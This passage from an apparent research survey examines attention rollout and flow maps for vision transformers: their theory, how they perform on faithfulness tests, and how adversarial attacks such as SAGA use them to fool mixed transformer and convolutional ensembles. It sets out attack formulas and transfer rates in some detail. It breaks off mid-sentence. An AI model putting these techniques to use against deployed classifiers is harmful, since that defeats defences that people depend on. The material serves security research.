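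Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue by contradiction that raw attention weights are not Shapley values. If they were, efficiency would require the payoff to equal the sum of all attention weights, and a token's credit would be the total attention it receives. But when a token is removed, the softmax redistributes its share among the remaining tokens, so the weights assigned by each remaining token still sum to 1. Every token that attends to others therefore adds exactly 1 to the payoff of any coalition it joins, and its credit must be 1. These credits cannot all be 1, because some tokens always receive more attention than others outside degenerate cases. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say a simple extension of the argument also rules out rollout.

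The proposition claims that attention weights are not the Shapley values of any game. This is too strong, because they are always the Shapley values of the additive game, in which the value of a set of tokens is the sum of their weights. The argument works only if the weights are recomputed when a token is removed, whereas the positive result about flow keeps the solution fixed. Much of the contrast between flow and raw attention comes from this difference.

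The payoff in the flow game is the total flow, not the model's prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow does not reflect whether the prediction is correct, but say that it does reflect the model's confidence. For a classifier with a class token, however, the total flow is 1 for every image, regardless of the model's confidence. The weights leaving the class token sum to 1, so at most 1 can flow, and dividing the flow in the proportions that rollout assumes gives exactly 1.

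### Competing tokens and ambiguous flows

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) identifies a gap in the proof. Tokens in the same layer can share limited capacity elsewhere in the graph, even with no edge between them, so the flow one token adds can depend on whether the other is already present. The paper's counterexample is the bottleneck from the last section, where the flow through two tokens must share a capacity of 0.5. Symmetry requires a credit of 0.25 for each token, but a maximum-flow algorithm may send all the flow through one of them.

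Metzger and colleagues repair this by computing a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and defining a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' maxima. The scores are then Shapley values by the additive construction, a correspondence they call trivial. The payoff is also no longer an amount that could flow through the network. In the three-token example from the last section, the separate maxima of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.45 add up to 1.70, but the total flow out of the class token can be at most 1.

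Azarkhalili and Libbrecht object that a maximum flow need not be unique. They built each graph twice, the second time with every edge reversed and the source and target exchanged. The total flow was the same, but the flows on individual edges differed for every combination of token count and depth they tried. A game has only one set of Shapley values, so scores that change when the graph is reversed cannot be Shapley values.

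The three-token example shows how large the ambiguity can be. The first three rows of the table below are all maximum flows from the class token, each with a total of 1.

| Scores | class | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maximum flow | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Another maximum flow | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.450 |
| Rollout, also a maximum flow | 0.395 | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| Separate maximum for each token | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
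| Shapley values, flow recomputed for each coalition | 0.475 | 0.250 | 0.275 |

An attacker allowed to perturb one patch would choose $a$ under the first solution and $b$ under the second. Rollout is one of the maximum flows, so the original theorem, taken literally, would also make rollout scores Shapley values, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say is impossible.

The last row follows the definition of the game without fixing the flow in advance. The maximum flow is 0.9 if it may reach only the class token and $a$, 1 for the class token and $b$, and 0.8 for $a$ and $b$. Together with the separate maxima and the total of 1, these payoffs determine the Shapley values. The Shapley values rank $b$ above $a$, the reverse of the order given by the separate maxima. Computing them for a real image would again require evaluating an enormous number of coalitions.

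The log barrier of Azarkhalili and Libbrecht solves the uniqueness problem, so the same capacities and barrier strength always give the same scores. Their proof that these scores are Shapley values repeats the earlier argument, with the flow computed once and the payoff defined as the sum of the tokens' outflows. The proof does not make the payoff more relevant to the prediction. Capacities that include gradients make the graph depend on the class, but the payoff is still an amount of flow rather than a change in the class score.

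### Why rollout loses detail with depth

Rollout has no such ambiguity, because a matrix product has one value. Its problem is that the maps for different starting tokens converge as layers are added. Each row of the product is a weighted average of the rows from the layer below, and averages of the same rows are closer together than the rows themselves.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed this with the Dobrushin contraction coefficient, a standard tool in the theory of Markov chains:

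$$\kappa(P) = \max_{i,k}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|.$$

The total variation distance between two rows is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. It is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one row into the other. The coefficient is the largest such distance between any two rows. It is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when at least two rows have no overlap.

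In the three-token example, the rows of the first layer's corrected matrix are $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, $(0.05, 0.9, 0.05)$ and $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$. The distances are

$$\text{class and } a:\ \tfrac12(0.55+0.6+0.05) = 0.6,$$
$$\text{class and } b:\ \tfrac12(0.5+0.2+0.7) = 0.7,$$
$$a \text{ and } b:\ \tfrac12(0.05+0.8+0.75) = 0.8,$$

so $\kappa = 0.8$. Suppose now that some feature has the value 1 in $a$ and 0 in the other tokens. After this layer the values are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, and the gap between the largest and smallest has shrunk from 1 to 0.8. No feature can keep a larger share of its range.

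The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. If twelve layers each have a coefficient of 0.8, their product has a coefficient of at most $0.8^{12}$, or about 0.07. This also limits how much the upper layers can affect the map. If the product of the lower layers has a coefficient of 0.07, any change to the attention above them changes the final map by at most 7% of its size. But much of the information used for the prediction reaches the class token in these upper layers.

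Biccari and colleagues prove that a rollout matrix with a small coefficient $\kappa$ is close to one in which every row equals the average row. For $n$ tokens, the absolute differences between any row and the average row sum to at most $2\kappa(n-1)/n$. The class token's map is then nearly the same as the map for a patch of empty sky. A collapsed rollout can still produce a map with bright, well-defined spots, because the coefficient is 0 both when every row is uniform and when every row puts its entire weight on the same patch.

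The residual correction slows this convergence. Biccari and colleagues show that the corrected matrix has a coefficient of at most $(1+\kappa(W))/2$, where $\kappa(W)$ is the coefficient of the layer's raw attention matrix $W$. In the example, the raw coefficient is 0.6 and the corrected one is 0.8, equal to the bound. They also prove a lower bound of $(n-2)/(2(n-1))$ for a single corrected layer, which is 0.497 for 197 tokens, so one layer cannot do much more than halve the differences. The upper bound alone does not guarantee that the rollout collapses, because the coefficients of later layers could approach 1.

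Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, worked out when the upper bound is exact. The condition is that, in at least one of the pairs of tokens whose attention rows differ most, each token attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. Two tokens that attend only to each other violate this condition as much as possible. Their raw rows have no overlap, so $\kappa(W)=1$, but adding the identity and halving gives two rows of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and a coefficient of 0. On patch tokens, the condition held for 64% of image-layer pairs in the original ViT-B/16 and for over 99.9% in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels.

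### Collapsed maps of working models

Biccari and colleagues measured the coefficient in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. It was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, although the models explained between 68% and 70% of the variance in age at every depth. The average row stayed about eight times as far from uniform in trained models as in models with random weights, so the attention patterns still showed some effect of training even where the starting token no longer mattered.

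For vision transformers, Rola reports coefficients of 0.093 and 0.075 for the small and base versions of DINOv2, which have 12 layers each, and 0.0022 for the large version, which has 24. These coefficients come from rollout matrices averaged over 512 images, and averaging can lower a coefficient but cannot raise it. The bound applies to each image separately, and its mean was 0.44 for the small model, 0.36 for the base model and 0.065 for the large one. So the maps of individual images must be nearly independent of the starting token in the large model, while the bound allows considerable differences in the two smaller ones.

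The large model's patch tokens support segmentation and depth estimation, which need a separate answer for each part of an image, so the tokens themselves cannot have converged like this. Rola concludes that the attention analysis "predicts a collapse that does not happen". Something that rollout omits or misrepresents must keep the tokens distinct. One thing it misrepresents is the residual connection, which it gives a fixed weight of one half, whereas DINOv2 scales each layer's contribution by learned factors.

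That fixed weight strongly affects the result. If attention has weight $\lambda$ and the residual connection has weight $1-\lambda$, the bound for one layer becomes $1-\lambda(1-\kappa(W))$. With $\kappa(W)=0.6$, the bound over twelve layers is about 0.07 for $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.61 for $\lambda=0.1$.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a sharper version for language models in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As long as the model's weights stay within certain bounds, rollout collapses onto the first token if and only if the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers is infinite. A fixed weight of one half therefore leads to collapse as depth goes to infinity. When they estimated $\lambda$ separately for each layer, the average distance between rollout and measured token influence was about 85% smaller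 than with the fixed weight. For some of their models they also included the value and output projections in the matrices, so the residual weights may not account for the whole improvement. Image classifiers usually don't restrict attention to earlier tokens, but rollout uses the same fixed weight for them.

Training can speed up the loss of detail. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026), one of the few works to compare trained and random attention matrices, reports that products of matrices from a trained transformer approach identical rows faster than products of random ones.

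### What both maps leave out

Attention rollout and attention flow use only the attention weights and the identity matrix, so several other parts of the computation can affect the scores only by changing the attention weights.

The value vectors and the output projection determine what a token passes on. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two patches whose value vectors, after the projection, have lengths of 0.1 and 2. Their contributions have lengths of 0.07 and 0.6, so the patch with the smaller weight contributes more than eight times as much. The feed-forward networks and normalisation can then amplify or suppress these contributions.

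As the last section explained, both maps also add up contributions that should cancel, and the plain versions take no account of the class.

The maps may also mislead an attacker because they treat the attention weights as fixed. Changing a patch changes its queries and keys, and with them the attention weights in every later layer. A patch that receives little attention in the original image may receive a lot after the attacker alters it.

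### From the attention graph to the prediction

Multiplying the weights and biases of any vision transformer's final classifier by −1 makes the model predict the class it had ranked last. This does not change the attention matrices, so the rollout and flow maps stay the same. A theorem whose assumptions concern only the attention matrices therefore applies to both the original and the altered model, so it cannot show which patches support either model's prediction.

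Metzger and colleagues give an example from text. A language model classified "John is a good killer." as negative with a probability of 89%. Adding a smiling emoji changed the most likely label to positive, at 59%. Although the emoji had reversed the prediction, and so would have been the most effective target for an attacker, it had little flow, while "killer" still had the highest flow among the ordinary words.

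The Shapley conditions do not close this gap. The null-player condition, for example, does not guarantee that a patch with no flow is irrelevant. In a single maximum flow for the whole graph, a patch can get nothing because other tokens used the capacity, as happened to $a$ in one solution of the three-token example. If the maximum flow is computed separately for each token, no patch scores exactly zero unless rounding or a deliberate threshold has removed the small weights, because the softmax makes every weight positive. Even then, the condition would guarantee only that the patch contributes nothing to the flow.

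Biccari and colleagues prove one bound that involves the model's output. They write the model as a linear function of the rollout matrix times the input, plus an error term. An input's average Shapley importance for the output is then at most a multiple of the total rollout score it receives from all tokens, plus twice the largest possible error. The bound requires the inputs to be statistically independent and the rollout matrix to be the same for every input. Vision transformers meet neither condition, because neighbouring image patches are strongly correlated and attention changes with the image. The error term also isn't guaranteed to be small for a real transformer. Even under its assumptions, the bound can only rule out high importance for inputs with low rollout scores. It can't show that an input with a high score is important.

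The contraction results are more useful to an attacker because they concern the map itself. Where the coefficient is small, the map can contain little that is specific to the class token, so weighting a gradient by the class token's rollout is nearly the same as weighting it by the average over all tokens. Rola gives whole-rollout coefficients only for DINOv2, so it is still unclear how far this applies to the supervised classifiers that most attacks target. The results also don't establish whether the highest-scoring patches matter to a prediction. Testing that requires changing those patches and running the model again.

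## Tests of whether the maps find the regions a model uses

Abnar and Zuidema ran such a test when they introduced rollout and flow, though on words rather than image patches. Later tests on images similarly alter the parts that a map ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes.

### The original test, on sentences

Abnar and Zuidema used the small six-layer transformer that predicts with 96% accuracy whether a verb will be singular or plural. For each of 2,000 sentences, they replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. This gave every word an importance score that did not depend on attention. The gradient with respect to each word gave a second score. They compared the attention maps with both scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about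 0 when they are unrelated.

| Scores from the class token | Correlation with blanking | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Rollout, all six layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow, all six layers | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In this model, rollout and flow match the effect of blanking words far better than last-layer attention does, but first-layer attention does nearly as well as either. Each token in the first layer still represents a single word, so its attention weights don't need to be traced back to the input words. Only flow's correlation with the gradient is clearly higher than first-layer attention's. These results are averages, and rollout's correlation with blanking varied widely across sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

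The second model was DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on 100 sentences, using only the gradient comparison. The average last-layer correlations were all close to zero: 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviation was about 0.2, so each average is uncertain by about 0.02, and the order of the three averages is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

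The verb-number result is weak evidence about images because verb number usually depends on one word, and blanking that word has a large effect. A photograph of a dog may contain sixty patches of dog, and blanking any one of them may change almost nothing, which leaves little effect for a map's scores to correlate with. The DistilBERT results also show that a good result on one transformer may not carry over to another, even within text.

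### Deletion, insertion and localisation

Tests on images deal with this redundancy by removing many patches together. A deletion test has four steps:

1. Compute the map and rank the pixels or patches from highest score to lowest.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a neutral fill, often zeros, and run the model again.
3. Repeat with a larger share each time, until most or all of the image has gone.
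4. Plot the probability of the predicted class against the share removed, and take the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the patches the model uses first, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and an experimenter removes a quarter of the image at a time. A removal order that gives 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 has an area of 0.21, and one that gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 has an area of 0.59. Some researchers plot accuracy over many images instead of the probability for one.

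An insertion test instead starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. A third version removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. If the map is good, the prediction stays intact for as long as possible.

Localisation tests compare the map with an outline or box that a person drew around the object. One common measure keeps the part of the map above a threshold, then divides the area it shares with the object by the total area the two cover. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if it lies inside the object's box. These tests need no further runs of the model, but they measure agreement with a person's idea of what matters. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly.

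### Rollout beside methods that use gradients

Chefer and colleagues published the first large comparison on images along with their relevance method. They ran removal tests on ViT-Base with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and localisation tests on 4,276 images with outlined objects. Their removal tests measured accuracy with 10% to 90% of the pixels removed.

| Map | Highest-ranked removed first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) |
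|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| Relevance of last-layer attention | 19.6 | 50.5 | 57.9 |
| Relevance and gradients, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks, weights the features of a late layer by the gradient of the class score. Rollout beats both Grad-CAM and last-layer attention in these tests, so combining the layers helps. The method that adds relevance and gradients beats rollout on all three measures. Chefer and colleagues also tried that method on the last layer alone, and class information from that one layer worked about as well as rollout's attention from all twelve. It scored 18.0 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and 59.9 on overlap, both better than rollout, and 52.4 when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, which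 was slightly worse.

These results date from 2020 and cover one early model. In 2024, Mehri and colleagues tested three others: EVA Large, which was among the most accurate vision transformers available and uses 14-pixel patches; a ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches; and a model that classifies bone X-rays. They concluded that attention-based methods from text research, most of which combine layers by rollout, were not competitive with the gradient-weighted method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2021. Adding up maps from several starting layers, instead of multiplying through all the layers, raised these methods' scores on every measure.

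Photographs with several objects are harder for rollout, because it produces the same map for every class. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, removed the 196 patches of each image one by one, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and took the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, where a larger difference is better. They used images from ImageNet, most of which have one main object, and images from VOC and COCO that contain objects of two classes.

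| Map | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Relevance and gradients | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Su and Luo's method, BiCAM, weights attention by class gradients, as does AG-CAM. All three class-specific methods score higher on images with two classes than on ImageNet, while rollout scores lower. On the VOC images, removing patches in rollout's order gave an area of 0.71, against 0.47 to 0.52 for the others. An attacker who wanted to hide the elephant in a photograph of an elephant and a zebra could use much of the budget on the zebra by following the rollout map.

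Localisation scores from different papers can be hard to reconcile. Chefer and colleagues found a pixel accuracy of 73.5% for rollout and 79.7% for their own relevance method. Su and Luo found that rollout scored higher, with 62.1% against 58.6%. One likely reason is that Chefer and colleagues set the threshold for each map at its mean, while Su and Luo set it at half of the map's range. A map with a few very bright spots has little area above the second threshold. In Su and Luo's test, 91% of the area marked by the relevance map lay on the object, but the map marked only 22% of the object.

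*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result for rollout. It compares 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, but tests rollout on only one of its eight models, ViT-B/16, because the others have no class token. In the pointing game, rollout's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's box on 64% of images. A random pixel does so on 61%, because the boxes are so large. With 1,000 images, sampling error alone is about 1.5 percentage points, so rollout's peak is hardly better than chance.

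On the same model, Grad-CAM scored 93% when applied to a different layer than Chefer and colleagues had used, and AttnLRP, a recent form of relevance propagation, scored 83%. The plain gradient scored 65%, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored 85%. By this measure, rollout was no better than the gradient that a white-box attacker already has, and the attacker could improve on both by averaging the gradient over a few noisy copies. *HiLRP* (2026) found a similar pattern in two plain vision transformers, where rollout scored 0.64 and 0.48, and a method that multiplies attention by its gradient scored 0.74 and 0.86.

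The pointing game is a harsh test of a broad map, since one bright patch in the wrong place makes the map fail even if the rest of it is good. But Nishankar and colleagues also measured how concentrated each map was, on a scale where an even map scores 0. Rollout scored 0.13 and the plain gradient 0.64. Multiplying a gradient by a nearly flat map barely alters the gradient's proportions, so the attack hardly changes. Flatness also helps to explain why rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods on this model when the researchers added slight noise to the image, since a nearly flat map has little variation for the noise to disturb.

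Rollout's best result comes from industrial images. Jia and colleagues trained a small vision transformer from scratch on 64-by-64-pixel maps of semiconductor wafers, in which the pattern of faulty chips determines the class. With zeros as the fill, rollout had a deletion area of 0.211. Last-layer attention had 0.367, and Grad-CAM had 0.492, no better than the 0.480 of a random order. The model and the fill were the same, so the differences in score come from the maps. RISE, which runs the model on 4,000 randomly masked copies of each image and scores a region by the model's confidence when that region is visible, reached 0.093 without access to the model's weights.

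The advantage shrank on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects, for which Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained on ImageNet. Rollout's deletion area was 0.770, against 0.857 for last-layer attention and 0.656 for RISE. Jia and colleagues also tested three other models with Grad-CAM. Rollout overlapped with the real defects better than any of the Grad-CAM maps, at 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141, but its deletion area was the highest, and so the worst, of the four. Part of that may be due to the model rather than the map, since a model that tolerates missing pixels gets a large area whatever order they are removed in. Still, marking the defect was clearly not the same as marking what the classifier relies on.

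Rollout outperformed last-layer attention in every removal test that reported scores for both, on wafers, product photographs and ImageNet. This gives attackers who use a single-layer map some reason to switch to rollout. Class-specific methods mostly outperformed rollout, however. Chefer, Su and Luo, Nishankar and Jia, with their colleagues, all left flow out of these image tests, so the evidence for flow as a guide to image regions still comes only from tests on sentences.

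### Background patches that attract attention

Some errors in attention maps come from the way large models use their tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed isolated bright spots in attention maps, often on plain background such as sky or wall. The tokens at these spots had output vectors about ten times as long as those of other tokens. In the largest version of DINOv2, these tokens made up 2.4% of the total and began to stand out around layer 15 of 40.

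To test what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. The models predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. Long tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but much better for classifying the whole image. On a set of aircraft photographs, classification accuracy was 79.1% with one long token and 17.1% with one ordinary token. The researchers concluded that the vision transformer recognises patches that add no information to their neighbours, discards their content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

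The class token's attention to such a token may be useful to the model, but the token's position gives almost no information about where its content came from. An attacker who relies on an attention map from a single late layer would put part of the budget on empty sky. These tokens appeared only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2 and were absent from the original DINO. In DeiT-III, a supervised classifier of the kind that attacks usually target, they appeared even at Base size.

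Rollout should correct the error if the long token collected its content through attention, but the size of the correction depends on how much the token attends to itself. Suppose the class token attends to a long token whose content passed through six earlier layers, with a self-weight of 0.8 in each. The corrected matrix then keeps $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ of the token's score in place per layer, so after six layers at least $0.9^6 = 53\%$ of the score remains on the sky. With a self-weight of 0.005, roughly the average for 197 tokens, the share would be under 2%. The future sinks in the CLIP example are tokens with a high self-weight.

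Darcet and colleagues removed the bright spots by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch and that the model discards at the end. One register was enough to clear the visible spots, but the researchers used four. DeiT-III's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.7%. A program that uses the model's features to find objects without labels improved from 11.7% to 27.1% on DeiT-III and from 35.3% to 55.4% on DINOv2, but fell slightly on OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. An attacker should get a cleaner map from a model with registers, at least in the late layers.

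*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) offers a fix that requires no retraining. It identifies the neurons that create the long tokens and edits their activations while the model runs. An attacker with full access to a model could do the same to a copy before computing the map. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports a different explanation of the cause from Jiang and colleagues, who argue that the softmax is responsible. Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so a head must assign all its weight even when no token is useful to it, and a few tokens end up with that weight. If they are right, some of the attention on background patches carries no information about the image, and tracing it back through the layers would not make it useful.

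How common the problem is depends on how outlier tokens are defined. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff length of 150 for DINOv2 based on a visible gap between two groups of tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) covers a range of architectures and labels the longest 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. Every model has a longest 2%, so the number of outliers can't show whether a separate group exists. Better evidence would be a difference between those tokens and the rest in some other property, such as similarity between patches, which the paper also compares.

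### What a removed patch tests

Deletion tests produce images unlike those the model was trained on, so the model may lose confidence because of the black squares added to a photograph as well as the missing content. Jia and colleagues checked how much this matters by repeating the wafer test with blurred pixels in place of zeros. For the same trained model, rollout's area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, rose from 0.221 to 0.693. Rollout fell from first to third among the four pairs of model and map, and a convolutional network with Grad-CAM came first at 0.559.

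For wafers, replacing removed patches with zeros is arguably better than blurring them, because zero already means "no chip here" and the model may still recognise a small cluster of faults after blurring. Photographs have no value that naturally means "nothing". Mehri and colleagues avoided choosing a replacement by dropping the tokens of removed patches from the input and keeping the true positions of the others, which a transformer allows but a convolutional network does not. The model still receives an incomplete image.

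Vision transformers can also classify images well with patches missing. In the insertion tests of Mehri and colleagues, adding patches in random order did surprisingly well, because a scattered sample of patches was soon enough for the model to predict the right class. Random order did poorly in deletion tests for the same reason. *HiLRP* attributes the failure of another common metric, the correlation between a map and the drop in class score when regions are removed, to this robustness. If removing an important region barely lowers the class score, there is almost no drop for the map to correlate with. Nishankar and colleagues found correlations between −0.07 and 0.09 across all their methods and models, with no statistically detectable difference between methods.

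Removing patches cumulatively brings a further difficulty, as Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, point out. By the time the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels goes, the other nine tenths have gone already, so the test never shows what that tenth does by itself. They found that common removal scores could not tell some leading methods from random maps. Their alternative sorts the pixels by score into $K$ groups of equal size and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour. Let $s_i$ be the total score of group $i$ and $d_i$ the resulting drop in the model's confidence. For every pair with $i$ ranked above $j$, they compute

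$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}, \qquad c_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The result is 1 if every higher-scoring group matters at least as much as every lower-scoring one, and −1 if the order is always wrong. Mistakes between groups with very different scores lower the result most. This suits attacks that use the scores as weights, because they depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Wu and colleagues found that using gradients and combining several layers each made attention-based maps more faithful by this measure. Its rankings correlated only weakly with those of older measures, at 0.18 to 0.22, so a map that does well on one may do badly on another.

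### Importance and sensitivity

Even a perfect deletion score would not show whether a map helps with small perturbations. Deleting a patch measures the effect of one large change, but the effect of a small perturbation depends on the size of the gradient inside the patch, and ranking patches by these two effects can give opposite orders.

Suppose a model's score for the correct class is

$$F = \min(1,\, 2u) + 3v - 4w,$$

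where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the brightness of three patches, each between 0 and 1, and the image has $u = 1$, $v = 0.2$ and $w = 0$. The table gives the drop in $F$ when a patch becomes zero, and the largest drop when its brightness may change by at most 0.05.

| Patch | Drop when deleted | Largest drop within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| $v$ | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| $w$ | 0.00 | 0.20 |

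The first patch, $u$, supplies most of the score, but it contains more evidence than the model needs, so changing it slightly has no effect. The third patch, $w$, is already black, so deleting it has no effect, but brightening it slightly is the attacker's best option. A map with an ideal deletion score would direct the attacker to $u$ first and $w$ last.

Abnar and Zuidema's two comparisons hint at the same difference in a real, more complex model. Rollout and flow both correlated more strongly with the effect of blanking a word than with the gradient, while last-layer attention correlated more strongly with the gradient. On that model, rollout and flow were therefore better guides to how removing a word would affect the prediction than to the prediction's sensitivity to a slight change in the word. An attack with a small perturbation budget relies on that sensitivity, which the attacker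 can compute directly from the gradient.

Patch attacks are closer to a deletion test because they make large changes. But the attacker chooses what to put in the patch, and the best choice is rarely a black square and may be a pattern that supports another class. Such a pattern may work well even on an area of plain wall whose deletion doesn't change the model's output.

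## Attention-weighted gradients against mixed ensembles

Mahmood and colleagues built SAGA to break a defence that pairs a vision transformer with a convolutional network. The attack uses the rollout map to weight a transformer's gradient when adding it to another model's gradient. It may change every pixel, so it doesn't need the map to rank and choose patches. Several later attacks kept the rollout term.

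### An ensemble that looked safe

The idea for the defence came from a transfer study. Mahmood and colleagues compared seven ImageNet classifiers: three vision transformers, two ordinary residual networks (ResNets) and two Big Transfer models (BiT), which are large residual networks pretrained on a bigger image collection. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both models classified correctly. They attacked the first model with the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the momentum method, and recorded how often the most successful of the three fooled the second model.

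| Perturbation computed on | ViT-Large, 224 pixels | ViT-Large, 512 pixels | BiT-152x4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 89.1% | 39.6% | 27.4% | 40.1% |
| ViT-Large, 512 pixels | 43.4% | – | 26.3% | 23.2% |
| BiT-152x4 | 7.6% | 13.5% | – | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 24.4% | 86.7% |

Perturbations transferred easily from ViT-Base to ViT-Large at the same image size, and from one ResNet to the other. Those computed on the larger BiT model seldom fooled a transformer, and those computed on a transformer fooled that BiT model only about a quarter of the time. Transfer also varied between models of the same type. Perturbations from ViT-Base fooled ViT-Large less than half as often at 512 pixels as at 224, and the two BiT models fooled each other on only 24.9% and 28.0% of images. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from ViT-Large fooled the larger BiT model used there 44.7% of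 the time, compared with 13.7% in the other direction.

A defender might therefore keep one model of each type and pick one at random for each image. Mahmood and colleagues preferred this rule to majority voting, which an attacker can beat without fooling every model. They also rejected a rule that flags any image on which the models disagree, because it flags many unaltered images too.

A white-box attacker has the gradients of both models but could compute a perturbation using only ViT-Large at 512 pixels. That perturbation fools ViT-Large every time and BiT-152x4 26.3% of the time, so against a random choice between them it succeeds on (100 + 26.3)/2 = 63.15% of images. Robust accuracy seems to rise from 0% to 36.85% with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but this calculation assumes that the attacker ignores BiT-152x4.

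### The blended gradient

SAGA adds the gradients together before taking the sign. Let $g_k$ be the loss gradient of convolutional network $k$, $g_v$ that of transformer $v$, and $\alpha$ the step size as before. Each step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_k c_k\, g_k + \sum_v c_v\, \phi_v \odot g_v\right).$$

The coefficients $c_k$ and $c_v$ are single numbers that the attacker sets by hand for each model. The map $\phi_v$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. When the ensemble is a single convolutional network, the update reduces to projected gradient descent without the random start.

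The published formula for the map is

$$\phi_v = \left(\prod_{\ell=1}^{n_l} \sum_{h=1}^{n_h} \left(0.5\, W_{\ell,h} + 0.5\, I\right)\right) \odot x,$$

where $n_l$ is the number of layers, $n_h$ the number of heads, and $W_{\ell,h}$ the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. This is rollout with the residual correction, but it cannot be taken literally. The product in brackets has one row and one column per token, so it does not have the shape of the image $x$. A program must first take the class token's row and enlarge it to the size of the image. The formula also leaves open the order of multiplication, which matters for matrices.

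In another discrepancy, the formula sums the attention heads, while the accompanying text says that the attack averages them. Compared with averaging, summing multiplies each layer's matrix by the number of heads. For ViT-Large, with 16 heads and 24 layers, this scales the whole map by $16^{24}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. With a weight that large, ViT-Large's gradient would dominate that of any other model in the ensemble. But with equal coefficients, the BiT model's gradient dominated on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the program must have averaged the heads or rescaled the map.

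The factor $x$ multiplies the attention score by the brightness of the image. Two pixels in the same patch with values of 0.9 and 0.1 get weights that differ ninefold, even if rollout scores them equally. An orange object gets a high weight in its red values and a low one in its blue values. A black pixel gets a weight of zero, which removes the transformer's gradient there. Programs that overlay attention on a photograph commonly multiply the two, and the factor may have come from such a program. Mahmood and colleagues define images on a scale from 0 to 1, so the weights can't be negative, but many vision transformers take values rescaled to between −1 and 1. If an implementation used those values in the map, dark pixels would get negative weights, and the attack would change them in the direction that helps the transformer.

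### What the map can change

Multiplying a gradient by a positive weight doesn't change its sign, so SAGA against a single transformer is the same as projected gradient descent, except that pixels where the attention map is zero stay unchanged.

In a blend, the map can decide which model's gradient prevails. Take two pixels at which the transformer's gradient is +0.02 and the convolutional network's is −0.01, with equal coefficients. The map is 0.9 at the first pixel and 0.1 at the second:

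$$0.9 \times 0.02 - 0.01 = +0.008, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.02 - 0.01 = -0.008.$$

The attack brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, although both models have the same gradients at both. Where the two gradients already agree in sign, no positive map can alter the step. Where they disagree, the transformer prevails if

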